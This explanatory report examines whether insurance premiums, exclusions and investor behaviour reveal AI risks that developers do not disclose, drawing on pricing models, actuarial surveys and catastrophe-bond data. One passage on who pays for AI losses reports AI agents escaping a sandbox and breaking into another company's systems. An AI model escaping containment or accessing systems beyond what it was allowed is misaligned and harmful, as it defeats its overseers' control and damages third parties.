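# Insurers and institutional investors as sources of information and pressure on AI risk

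## What insurers and investors could know about AI risk that the public does not

When an AI system causes harm, insurers and investors bear part of the cost. An insurer promises to pay certain losses of a policyholder, up to a fixed limit, in return for a premium. An institutional investor, such as a pension fund or an asset manager, loses money because its shares or bonds in a company fall in value when the company has to pay damages. Both therefore have a financial reason to find out how dangerous a company's AI systems are before they commit money. If they do find out, outsiders might learn things about AI risk from the prices they ask and the business they refuse that they cannot learn elsewhere.

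Much of what the public knows about the safety of an AI model comes from the company that built it and wants to sell it, so outsiders could use another source. Testing and audit firms offer a second opinion, and by some estimates the UK alone has more than 500 of them. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. They see incentives as the deeper problem, because an audit firm that approves a bad system loses some reputation, while an insurer that approves one has to pay the claims.

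A Wall Street Journal report, republished in the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, describes insurance as proof that an outside party has assessed a risk and will cover it, often after simulation tests that amount to an audit of the technology. According to the report, insurers sell special policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure nervous regulators and investors. But a buyer who mainly wants that reassurance can get it with a small policy. The reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for AI errors with limits of up to $50 million, which would pay half a percent of a $10 billion claim. Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest developers in the tens of billions of dollars at least.

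### Who pays for an AI loss

The loss falls first on the victim, who may have their own insurance. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that a company's liability insurance routinely pays for injuries that the injured person's health insurance already covers. Cover can overlap in the same way when the victim is a business. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their sandbox (a closed testing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For such a case, *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, starts with the victim's own cyber insurance policy. These policies typically cover unauthorised access by any intruder, human or AI, so the victim could claim for the cost of restoring its data and for lost business.

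A company that uses AI may have to pay for the AI's mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it, which Trout and colleagues cite as a typical reliability failure. A company in that position might try to recover the money from its AI vendor, but it will often fail because vendors cap their liability in their contracts. A report from the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, traces the effect of these caps from vendors to the companies that deploy AI, and then to consumers. There are exceptions, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities (promises to make good another party's losses) without any cap.

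Victims can also sue the developer directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after a series of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over the product's design, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Both examples come from EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). A claim over a runaway agent would be harder to win. Stewarts expects that a claimant would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack, and that proof that the agent had "gone rogue" would probably not be enough.

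If the user or the developer does owe damages, its insurers pay up to the limit, provided that it holds the right kind of policy. Four kinds matter here:

- General liability insurance covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury or damage to property, for instance when a factory robot hurts someone.
- Professional liability insurance, which technology companies usually buy as "technology errors and omissions" cover, pays when a client sues over faulty work, such as an AI agent that put a bug into the client's code.
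- Cyber insurance covers the costs of break-ins and other failures of computer systems, above all the policyholder's own costs.
- Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders personally, and often claims by shareholders that the company misled them.

Most of these policies do not mention AI, so a court may have to decide whether they cover AI losses. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, though some insurers have begun to add exclusions, which remove a named kind of loss from the policy.

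Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have particular reason to fear correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once. According to figures from Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. An insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more customers if the new customers use the same model.

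Losses that insurance does not cover fall on the company, and therefore on its shareholders. EconoFact describes AI companies that considered setting investor money aside for legal costs because they could not buy enough cover. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If the company cannot pay the full damages a court could award, it is judgment-proof, and the victims or the state bear the remaining loss. The usual precedent is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Insurers then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government provided it at subsidised rates. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but consider scenarios above roughly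 $50 billion nearly uninsurable without government involvement.

Each party in this chain is exposed to only part of the range of possible losses, which limits what others can learn from its behaviour. The Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt an AI developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger. Similarly, an insurer that has sold a $50 million limit loses $50 million whether the total damage comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has good reason to study how likely a serious loss is but little reason to study how bad the loss could get. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) therefore concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic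 risks from advanced AI. The public carries most of that risk but, unlike an insurer, does not quote a price for it.

### Three conditions

The claim under test is that the behaviour of insurers and investors tells outsiders something about AI risk that AI companies do not disclose. For this to be true, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The insurer or investor learns something that the public does not know.
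2. It acts on what it has learned, by changing the price or the terms or by refusing the business.
3. Outsiders can see the action and can separate it from other causes.

Each of the later sections tests one or more of these conditions. None of them is safe to assume.

CSIS considers missing information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers cannot see which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem and relied on long questionnaires. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this works badly. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Some survey evidence also suggests that underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer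 accepts, and on what terms) are not especially well informed about AI. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys put different questions to different people, so the gap is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that underwriters have inside knowledge.

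Trout is more hopeful. He observes that cyber insurers have started to scan their customers' systems continuously, and that anyone with access to a live AI system can stress-test it cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. If insurers ran such tests routinely, they could learn things that the system's owner had never written down.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Most cyber insurers price a policy by the customer's revenue and industry, regardless of its security, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect AI insurers to do the same. Trout accepts that pricing may well be crude but argues that a premium that rises with the scale of a company's activity would still discourage reckless growth. That may be right about incentives, but a premium based on revenue and industry reveals nothing new, because anyone can look up a company's industry and, if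 it publishes accounts, its revenue. Silent cover is worse in this respect, since nobody priced the AI risk at all.

The third condition is perhaps the hardest to meet. Premiums are mostly private, and the actions that become public usually have several possible explanations. US insurers must file many of their policy forms with state regulators, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a spokesman for AIG told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the industry's standard forms automatically, as is common practice. Such a filing may not reflect any judgment about AI. Insurance also goes through cycles, in which prices rise and terms tighten because capital is scarce or losses elsewhere have been heavy.

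Share prices are public, but they reflect expected profits as well as risk. Investors reportedly placed orders for about six times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer. The orders alone don't show whether those investors think a disaster is unlikely, expect profits that outweigh the danger, or believe a disaster could cost them only what they paid for the shares.

### What it can mean for a firm to hide a risk

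The first condition concerns things the public does not know. These include three rather different situations, not all of which involve AI companies hiding information.

Sometimes a firm knows a fact and withholds it, such as an incident that never reached the press. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies have strong incentives to conceal their failures, so the public hears mainly about harms that companies could not conceal or that ended in court. An insurer can ask about such facts before it agrees to cover the firm. Legislatures can also require disclosure, and California's S.B. 53 now requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, as *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes.

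In another case, the firm itself lacks the information because, say, it has never tested how its agent behaves under attack or never found out why an incident happened. An insurer that insists on testing could produce new information, but an insurer could also leave the firm knowing less. Trout reports that after some cyber incidents, lawyers supplied by the insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because written findings could serve as evidence of negligence. The policyholder may therefore have learned less about the attack than it would have without insurance. Something similar could happen with AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny directors' and officers' cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He offered this as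 a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement, but it would also give executives a reason to prefer that staff not report such problems.

There are also risks that nobody, including the firm, can yet estimate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, which places extreme scenarios with little historical data among the hardest risks to insure, along with failures that hit many organisations at once. An insurer that declines such a risk is showing that it lacks information, which everyone else may well lack too, rather than that it knows something the public does not.

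A rough way to tell these situations apart is to compare how an insurer treats similar firms. If it covers one developer but turns down a rival of the same size with the same kind of product, private facts about the rival are a plausible explanation, whether the rival withheld them or the insurer's own tests found them. If the insurer turns down every developer, general uncertainty about the technology or the law explains the refusals just as well. Standard exclusions are likewise weak evidence about any particular firm, because they apply to a whole class of losses.

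### The main voices and their interests

Much of the case for insurance as a check on AI comes from people who would gain from a larger insurance market. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Its chief executive and co-founder, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, sits on the board of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Trout discloses that he finished the research for his 2025 paper before he joined AIUC and that the company did not fund it. The author note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, lists him as a consultant to the firm. None of this makes his arguments wrong, and he concedes a good deal to his critics, but some of the numbers warrant caution. A report by Trout and colleagues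 includes AIUC's own estimate that a lack of AI insurance could cost the United States some $200 billion in output over a decade. AIUC reached that figure by scaling an International Monetary Fund forecast in proportion to one input, without access to the full model. The report's many co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it states that a listed author need not agree with every claim.

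The leading sceptics are Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School of Tufts University. Neither has insurance to sell. Their case rests heavily on one precedent, cyber insurance, so its strength depends on how closely AI risk resembles cyber risk, and they note that AI harm is more often accidental than cyber harm.

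Brokers are paid for placing cover, so they have reason to dislike anything that reduces it. Nick Studer, head of Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a step backwards, and Marsh will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs insists on such exclusions. Law firms that act for policyholders, such as Stewarts, give similar advice. Insurers also have mixed motives, since an exclusion protects them from losses they never included in their premiums and creates demand for a separate AI policy.

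The two sides agree that some disclosure should be mandatory. Trout calls for transparency requirements because insurers and their customers will otherwise sometimes find it cheaper to hide an incident than to prevent the next one. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting of AI incidents because insurers failed for more than two decades to collect the equivalent data on cyber attacks.

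## How insurers price a rare, large loss, and what can be read back from the price

An insurer that has looked into a company's AI systems and agreed to cover them puts its view of the danger into the premium. An outsider who learned the premium could not simply read that view off, because a premium also pays for things that have little to do with the policyholder:

premium = expected insured loss + risk load + expenses and profit

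The expected insured loss is the average amount the insurer expects to pay per year. The insurer calculates it by multiplying each possible payment by its yearly probability and adding up the results. The payment for any one accident is the smaller of the actual loss and the policy's limit. Expenses include brokers' commissions, staff and claims handling. Most policies also require the policyholder to pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible, but the examples below leave it out.

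The risk load is what the insurer charges for bearing uncertainty and tying up capital. With a rare, large loss, the insurer owes nothing in most years and then owes the whole limit in one year. It has to hold enough capital to pay in that year, and rating agencies check whether it does. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, for example, tests 20 reinsurers against a year of natural catastrophes so severe that it should come only once in 250 years. The shareholders who supply the capital want a return on it, which policyholders pay for. The insurer therefore can't set a price from the average loss alone. Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003), in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses*, point out that it needs to know how likely each size of loss is, both to charge for the risk and to stay solvent.

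*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) applies the usual pricing method to AI liability, following the European Union's rules on insurers' capital. The premium is the expected payouts plus a loading and a charge for capital, which grows with the gap between the worst cases and the expected amount. The case study concerns AI systems that read mammograms, where a missed cancer can lead to a payment of about $1 million and a false alarm costs about $1,200. The most accurate setting produced up to four times the tail risk of the most cautious one, so an insurer using this method would charge more for it. This assumes that the insurer can observe and enforce the setting.

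Correlated losses greatly raise the risk load. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies with a limit of $100 million each, and each policyholder has a 4% chance per year of a loss that uses up the limit. The insurer should expect four losses a year, costing $400 million. If the losses are independent, a year with more than ten of them happens less than once in 250 years, so $1 billion will cover the claims in almost any year. That is $600 million more than the expected claims, or $6 million per policy. If capital costs 6% a year, holding the extra $6 million adds $360,000 to each premium.

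Suppose that all 100 companies run the same AI model, so one fault would hit them all. Each company still has a 4% chance of a loss, and the expected claims are still $400 million a year, but in one year out of 25 the insurer owes $10 billion. For each policy, it needs $96 million of capital beyond the expected claims, and holding that capital costs $5.76 million a year. Before expenses, the premium rises from about $4.4 million to about $9.8 million.

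This is why insurers worry so much about shared models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses and a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for a risk to be insurable. It describes dependence on a few foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other companies build products) as the only AI risk that is really new for insurers.

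### From the price back to a probability

A policy with a $100 million limit and a rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) of 8% has a premium of $8 million. That rate is within the 6–10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for covering the most capable AI developers. To infer the probability of a loss from the premium, an outsider has to know how much of the $8 million is expected loss.

An insurer's loss ratio is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it earns. Trout gives the usual target as 40–60% and treats a ratio above 90% as a sign that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims. At a target of 50%, $4 million of the $8 million premium is expected loss. If every loss uses up the $100 million limit, the insurer must think the chance of a loss is 4% a year ($4 million divided by $100 million).

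Either assumption could be wrong. For an unfamiliar risk, the premium might be five times the expected loss rather than twice, or an average loss might use up only half the limit. The implied probability of a loss is the rate on line divided by the ratio of premium to expected loss, and then by the share of the limit that an average loss uses up.

| Premium as a multiple of expected loss | Average payment per loss | Expected loss per year | Implied yearly chance of a loss |
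|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million | $4 million | 4% |
| 5 | $100 million | $1.6 million | 1.6% |
| 2 | $50 million | $4 million | 8% |

The same premium is therefore consistent with a loss about every 12 years and with a loss about every 60 years. Waiting for claims would not quickly show how often losses occur. The chance of ten years without a loss is 66% at an annual loss probability of 4% and 85% at 1.6%, so a decade without a loss would hardly help to tell the two rates apart.

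Because the insurer's loss stops at the limit, the premium also does not reflect harm beyond it. Two developers might each have a 4% chance per year of a serious accident, which would do $100 million of damage at one and $100.1 billion at the other. The insurer would charge both $8 million, although the expected damage to everyone is $4 million a year from the first developer and just over $4 billion from the second. The extra $100 billion could affect the premium only indirectly. For example, if the same accident led to claims under the insurer's other policies, it would raise the risk load, but an outsider would have trouble telling this apart from other reasons for a high load.

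According to Trout, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and occasionally ten times as much for very large and complex customers. Professional liability cover for technology companies costs 0.3–3%. If half the premium covers expected losses and every loss reaches the full limit, the typical cyber rates imply a 0.025–0.25% chance of a loss each year. Actual claims must be more frequent than that, because many cyber incidents cost far less than the limit. An 8% rate is 16 times the top of the typical cyber range, but much of the difference could be risk load, so the insurer may not think the loss is 16 times as likely.

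### What insurers charge for disputed probabilities

The standard model in economics, as Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) describe it in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, assumes that an insurer cares only about its expected profit. Such an insurer would charge the same premium whether all experts agree that a risk is 1% or they disagree and 1% is the best estimate. Surveys of people who set premiums professionally suggest that they charge considerably more when experts disagree.

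In one of three postal surveys reported in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), underwriters at 43 insurance companies returned 171 questionnaires. Some priced cover for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals, with a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. They were told to leave out expenses and profit. When the experts in the scenario agreed on the probability and the cost, the average answer implied a premium of $17,500. The premium was $27,000 when the experts disagreed widely about the probability, and $32,300 when the cost was uncertain as well. Disagreement about the probability alone added 54% to the premium. It added about as much for an unnamed hazard but only 19% for earthquake damage to a factory.

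In the survey of actuaries, which drew 463 valid responses, prices were furthest from the expected loss when the probability was disputed and the losses were correlated. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so a price of $1 per computer would just cover the expected cost. When the faults were independent, the median price was about $1.05 with an agreed probability and $2 with a disputed one. When either all the computers would fail or none would, the median was about $1.22 with an agreed probability and $11 with a disputed one. Someone who read the $11 price as the expected loss would infer an 11% chance of failure, although the best estimate given to the actuaries was 1%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the result is relevant to AI because a fault in a widely used model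 also combines a disputed probability with correlated losses.

The third survey went to reinsurance underwriters, and only 123 of 1,390 sent back usable answers. For a defective batch of products, these underwriters charged about twice as much when both the probability and the cost were uncertain. Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some of them and found that they would probably write the policy at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was merely unfamiliar, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or doubted the quality of the information they had received. A surcharge may therefore reflect a general scientific dispute, while a refusal may reflect doubts about what a particular customer or its insurer has disclosed. The paper presents these interview findings as preliminary.

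Several people may add a margin for the same uncertainty. One actuary's notes show an expected loss of $35,000 multiplied by 1.25, with "Conf factor" written underneath. An underwriter who does not know about that step may add another margin, and the reinsurer may do the same. An outsider who sees only the final premium cannot tell how many margins it contains.

A later experiment found smaller average surcharges. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at US insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged home. Two modelling firms either both put the yearly probability at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5–2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, mean premiums were 25% higher for the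 shared range and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates, and median premiums were 50% to 92.5% higher.

Part of that surcharge may come from averaging. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who didn't mind ambiguity could also have charged 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues corrected for this and still found a significant surcharge. But their accepted manuscript puts the averaged expected loss at $1,125, whereas 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so the correction looks too small. The medians are harder to explain by averaging.

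All of these prices come from hypothetical questions, and none of the respondents risked losing a customer to a cheaper rival. Competition would probably shrink the surcharge. On the other hand, the modelling firms' estimates in the experiment differed by a factor of four, and expert estimates of the chance of an AI disaster can differ by much more.

### Catastrophe bonds: a market that publishes both numbers

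Catastrophe bonds provide evidence from real transactions. An insurer that wants protection against, say, a Florida hurricane issues a bond, and investors put up the money in advance. The insurer uses the money to pay claims if the hurricane comes, and otherwise returns it to the investors. In the meantime, the investors earn a spread, a yearly payment on top of the risk-free interest rate. The spread corresponds to the rate on line. Investors also receive a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss, and dividing the spread by that estimate shows how many times the expected loss they demand.

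In the last quarter of 2023, natural catastrophe bonds paid investors a spread averaging 3.4 times the expected loss, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by Artemis, a news service for this market. Bonds that covered cyber attacks and outages averaged 7.25 times, ranging from 5 to 10.3. Cyber bonds were new at the time, and AM Best links their high multiples to uncertainty about the risk. The surveys show roughly the same pattern, but these investors had money at stake. At these average multiples, an 8% spread would have implied a yearly expected loss of about 2.4% of the bond for natural catastrophes and 1.1% for cyber.

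The extra charge for novelty has since fallen. Artemis quotes two cyber specialists at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, who say it is "steadily eroding" as more investors enter the market. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that AM Best also sees a decline but says the charge has not disappeared. If AI cover follows the same path, its price could fall for years even if no one has concluded that AI is safer.

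Multiples on ordinary catastrophe bonds have also fallen, which surprised some specialists. AM Best did not expect them to drop much further, according to *Cat bond loss multiples unlikely to fall. Capital motivated to stay disciplined* (Artemis, 2024). But in an analysis published by Artemis, the consultancy Lane Financial put the multiple at 2.13 by the end of 2025, with an expected loss of 2.56% and a spread of 5.45%. It described its forward-looking multiples for 2026 as at or below the bottom of the range of the previous 25 years. The fund manager Plenum measured an average spread of 5.72% in late May 2026, down from 6.59% a year earlier (Artemis, 2026). Its expected loss was 2.39%, so the multiple was about 2.4. Spreads also move with the hurricane season, and by October they had reached their lowest level since 2017, according to *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*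 (Evans, 2026).

### The underwriting cycle

The main change between 2023 and 2026 was in how much capital was available to take on insurance risk; hurricanes did not become half as likely. Such changes in capital are the usual explanation for what the industry calls the underwriting cycle.

Kunreuther and colleagues summarise the economist Ralph Winter's 1991 account of the cycle. An insurer cannot pay out more than it owns, so its capital limits how much cover it can credibly sell. A very large loss uses up some of that capital, and replacing it by issuing shares is hard because outside investors know less about the business than its managers do. For a while, then, insurers can sell less cover, and its price goes up. Winter also predicts that insurers with several kinds of business will cut back most on the risks that are hardest to estimate, which would include AI.

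Premiums can rise because insurers are short of capital, even when the policyholder's risk hasn't changed. Suppose a hurricane drains the industry's capital and insurers begin to charge four times the expected loss instead of twice. The AI company in the earlier example now pays 16% of its limit instead of 8%, though its chance of a loss is still 4%. An outsider who kept dividing the premium by two would wrongly conclude that the chance had doubled to 8%.

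After September 11, 2001, insurance prices rose both because insurers had new information about risk and because they were short of capital. Trout reports that the premium Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Much of that was a correction, because insurers had previously included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. But insurers also raised prices and reduced cover for risks other than terrorism. They had learned little from the attacks about the chance of an ordinary fire, so the loss of capital better explains those changes.

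In 2026 the cycle is at the opposite point. Catastrophe bond issuance in the second quarter passed $11.3 billion, a record according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Risk-adjusted US reinsurance rates fell by 15–20% at the June and July renewals, according to a study by the reinsurer SCOR summarised in Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026). S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* observes that cyber insurance has become cheaper even though the threat is growing. Most cyber insurers have still stayed profitable, partly because they tightened terms or withdrew where they were losing money. Average prices can therefore fall even while insurers become stricter about which customers they accept.

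A general shortage of capital is not a very convincing explanation for the AI exclusions that insurers have been filing, because so much capital is available. However, these figures cover property and cyber risks, while many of the exclusions apply to general liability policies, where capital may be tighter.

### One price and many prices

A single premium gives an upper bound on the insurer's estimate of the expected insured loss, because an insurer that wants to cover its claims must expect them to total less than the premium. At a rate on line of 8%, it must think that the chance of a loss that uses up the limit is below 8% a year. The bound can fail in a new market, where Trout expects insurers to underprice to win customers and collect data on losses. There is no useful lower bound, because nearly the whole premium could be risk load.

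Under a liability policy, the implied probability is that of a claim the insurer has to pay, not that of an accident. If half of accidents led to no payment, because the victims could not prove that the company was at fault or because an exclusion applied, the probability of an accident would be twice the implied probability. A change in the law could also change the premium even if the technology stayed the same.

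Comparing firms removes some of these unknowns. Suppose the same insurer, in the same month and on the same terms, quotes one developer 8% of the limit and another 12%. If it applies the same multiple to both, it expects to lose one and a half times as much on the second, whatever the multiple is. The expected losses are 4% and 6% of the limit if the multiple is two, and 1.6% and 2.4% if it is five. But the multiples may differ. A developer that lets the insurer test its systems might get a lower price just because the insurer is less uncertain, even if its systems are no safer. The gap between the quotes would then partly measure openness, which outsiders may also want to know about.

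Comparing developers' quotes over time helps to distinguish changes at one firm from changes across the insurance market. If every developer's rate rises by half after a bad hurricane season, the likely cause is that insurers have less capital. If only one developer's rate rises, something about that developer has probably changed, or at least the insurer's view of it has.

Prices for different layers of cover could also show how likely insurers think larger losses are. A company may buy one policy for its first $100 million of losses and another for the next $100 million. If the annual premiums are 8% and 5% of those amounts, and both are twice the expected loss, insurers expect to pay 4% of the lower layer and 2.5% of the upper layer in an average year. Premiums that fall this slowly from layer to layer would suggest that insurers think an accident serious enough to trigger the first policy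 could easily cost more than $100 million.

The multiple probably changes as losses get rarer, though. When the actuaries in the 1993 paper priced correlated losses with disputed probabilities, they asked for 2.5 times the expected loss at a probability of one in ten, about 11 times at one in a hundred, and 10 times at one in a thousand. A high price for an upper layer may therefore reflect mostly risk load. There is no price for losses above the highest layer that any insurer will sell.

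## How a firm's private knowledge reaches its insurer

Inferring a probability from a premium is only worthwhile if the insurer knew something about the risk when it set the price. Much of what an insurer knows about a firm beyond the public record comes from the firm itself, which wants its risks to look small. Baker and Griffith studied this exchange in directors' and officers' insurance for *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007). They interviewed 41 people in the American market between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters from 14 companies. They found them through an industry association and then through referrals, so the sample isn't random, but buyers, brokers and sellers mostly gave consistent accounts.

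### From the application form to the claim

A firm that wants cover starts with an application form. The insurer asks about past lawsuits, the experience of the directors, planned acquisitions and share issues, and whether anyone already knows of something likely to lead to a claim. The firm attaches documents such as correspondence between its managers and auditors. It also signs a declaration that everything is true to the best of its knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". Outsiders see only the attachments that were already public.

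The law also requires businesses to be candid with insurers, though how much depends on the country. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer takes the risk, or on what terms. A business "ought to know" anything that a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. In the United States the duty to volunteer facts is generally weaker, so more depends on what the insurer asks. An AI developer would probably have to disclose a worrying test result to an insurer in London, but it would have no result to disclose if it had never run the test.

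Underwriters then do their own research, mostly in public sources such as securities filings and analysts' ratings. Some also have proprietary records. One insurer had kept a database since 1996 showing whether shareholders had ever sued a given director, and whether the case was minor or followed a corporate collapse.

Insurers get a firm's private information mainly from meetings between underwriters and the firm's senior managers, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. One broker thought firms were mostly forthcoming at these meetings, but another said there was some information a company could not release even then. Underwriters also can't always make full use of what they hear. One admitted that he would not fully understand a company's affairs by questioning its chief financial officer, so he paid attention to how managers dealt with problems and set their goals.

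Many interviewees said that a firm's "culture" and "character" mattered at least as much as formal features such as the number of independent directors. Baker and Griffith take culture to mean the incentives and constraints inside the firm, and character to mean how likely top managers are to put themselves first when they get the chance. Underwriters asked, for example, how bad news reaches senior management.

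A firm's private knowledge sometimes doesn't reach its insurer because the firm's own chief executive doesn't have it. A broker described a division president who ships extra goods to meet a quarterly target, does the same the next quarter, and then runs down the reserve for returned goods while telling his accountant to send any questions to him. The chief executive learns of the scheme only when it collapses, and until then could have answered every question from an underwriter honestly and still given a false picture. The same could happen at an AI company if news of a failed safety test never left the team that ran it.

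The insurer then sets a price based on what it has learned. Underwriters typically start from the company's stock market value and adjust for qualitative factors. A former underwriter recalled that he and his colleagues sat around a table and settled on a number from experience. In late 2005, most single policies had limits of $10 million or less, while companies worth more than $10 billion bought an average of about $158 million of cover, so they needed policies from many insurers, stacked in layers. The insurer of the bottom layer has the closest relationship with the firm, and those above it usually adopt its contract terms. The total premium therefore combines the judgments of insurers who may know quite different amounts about the firm.

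These insurers do little to supervise the firm after selling it a policy. A companion article by Baker and Griffith reports that they do not provide governance services. Much of what they know may therefore be a year old by the next renewal, and an AI developer can release several models in that time.

How much an insurer asks also depends on the underwriting cycle. One risk manager said his renewal application now took about a week, up from half an hour some 15 years earlier. But as the market softened and insurers competed harder, a broker found that some would do without certain written assurances from the firm. These insurers would also sell directors personal cover that the insurer could not rescind, meaning cancel from the start because of a false statement. Insurers may therefore learn less about the firms they cover when insurance is cheap.

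When shareholders sue, the insurer usually pays at least part of the settlement. Klausner (2013) found that insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of securities class actions, part in 28% and nothing in 15%. Core (2000) explains in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* why the facts may never come out. Directors' and officers' policies do not cover bad faith, but a settlement without an admission of bad faith counts as good faith, so executives have a strong incentive to settle before a court can rule. The insurer has to consent to the settlement and may by then know a good deal about what happened. Outsiders have the allegations and perhaps the settlement amount, but no finding on whether the allegations were true. Lawyers' control of reports on cyber breaches can also keep facts from coming out.

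An insurer that discovers a false answer can try to rescind the policy. Core thinks this threat is strong enough that the firm and the insurer should hold similar beliefs about the risk when they agree on a price. But a lawyer told Baker and Griffith that insurers find such cases hard to win, and pointed to failed attempts against Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco and Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, whose companies had major corporate scandals. If the lawyer is right, a firm with something to hide has less to fear from giving a false answer than the policy's terms imply.

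### What hidden knowledge does to a market

If firms do keep part of what they know from their insurers, the insurance market could shrink or collapse. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this can happen when one side of a market knows more about quality than the other. His example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are bad, but in insurance the buyer has the hidden knowledge.

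Adverse selection is the tendency of those who know they are riskier to buy more insurance. Suppose five AI companies each face a possible loss of $100 million, with yearly probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each company knows its own probability and would pay up to 25% more than its expected loss for full cover. The insurer knows only the average, 6%, so it charges everyone $6 million (leaving out expenses and risk load). The two safest companies would pay at most $2.5 million and $5 million, so they drop out. The remaining three have an average risk of 8%, so the insurer has to raise the price to $8 million. The 6% company would pay at most $7.5 million, so it drops out too. The last two have an average risk of 9% and are both willing to pay $9 million, so the insurer ends up covering only the two riskiest companies.

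In 1976, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that insurers can get customers to sort themselves by risk by offering a menu of contracts. Suppose an insurer offers just the 2% company and the 10% company a choice between $100 million of cover for $10 million and $20 million of cover for $400,000. The safe company takes the small policy, since it would pay at most $2.5 million for the large one. The small policy is worth $2.5 million to the dangerous company, which is $2.1 million more than its price. The large policy is worth $12.5 million to it, which is $2.5 million more than its price, so it takes the large one. Each company's choice reveals its risk, and anyone who could see the policy limits would learn it without reading the application forms.

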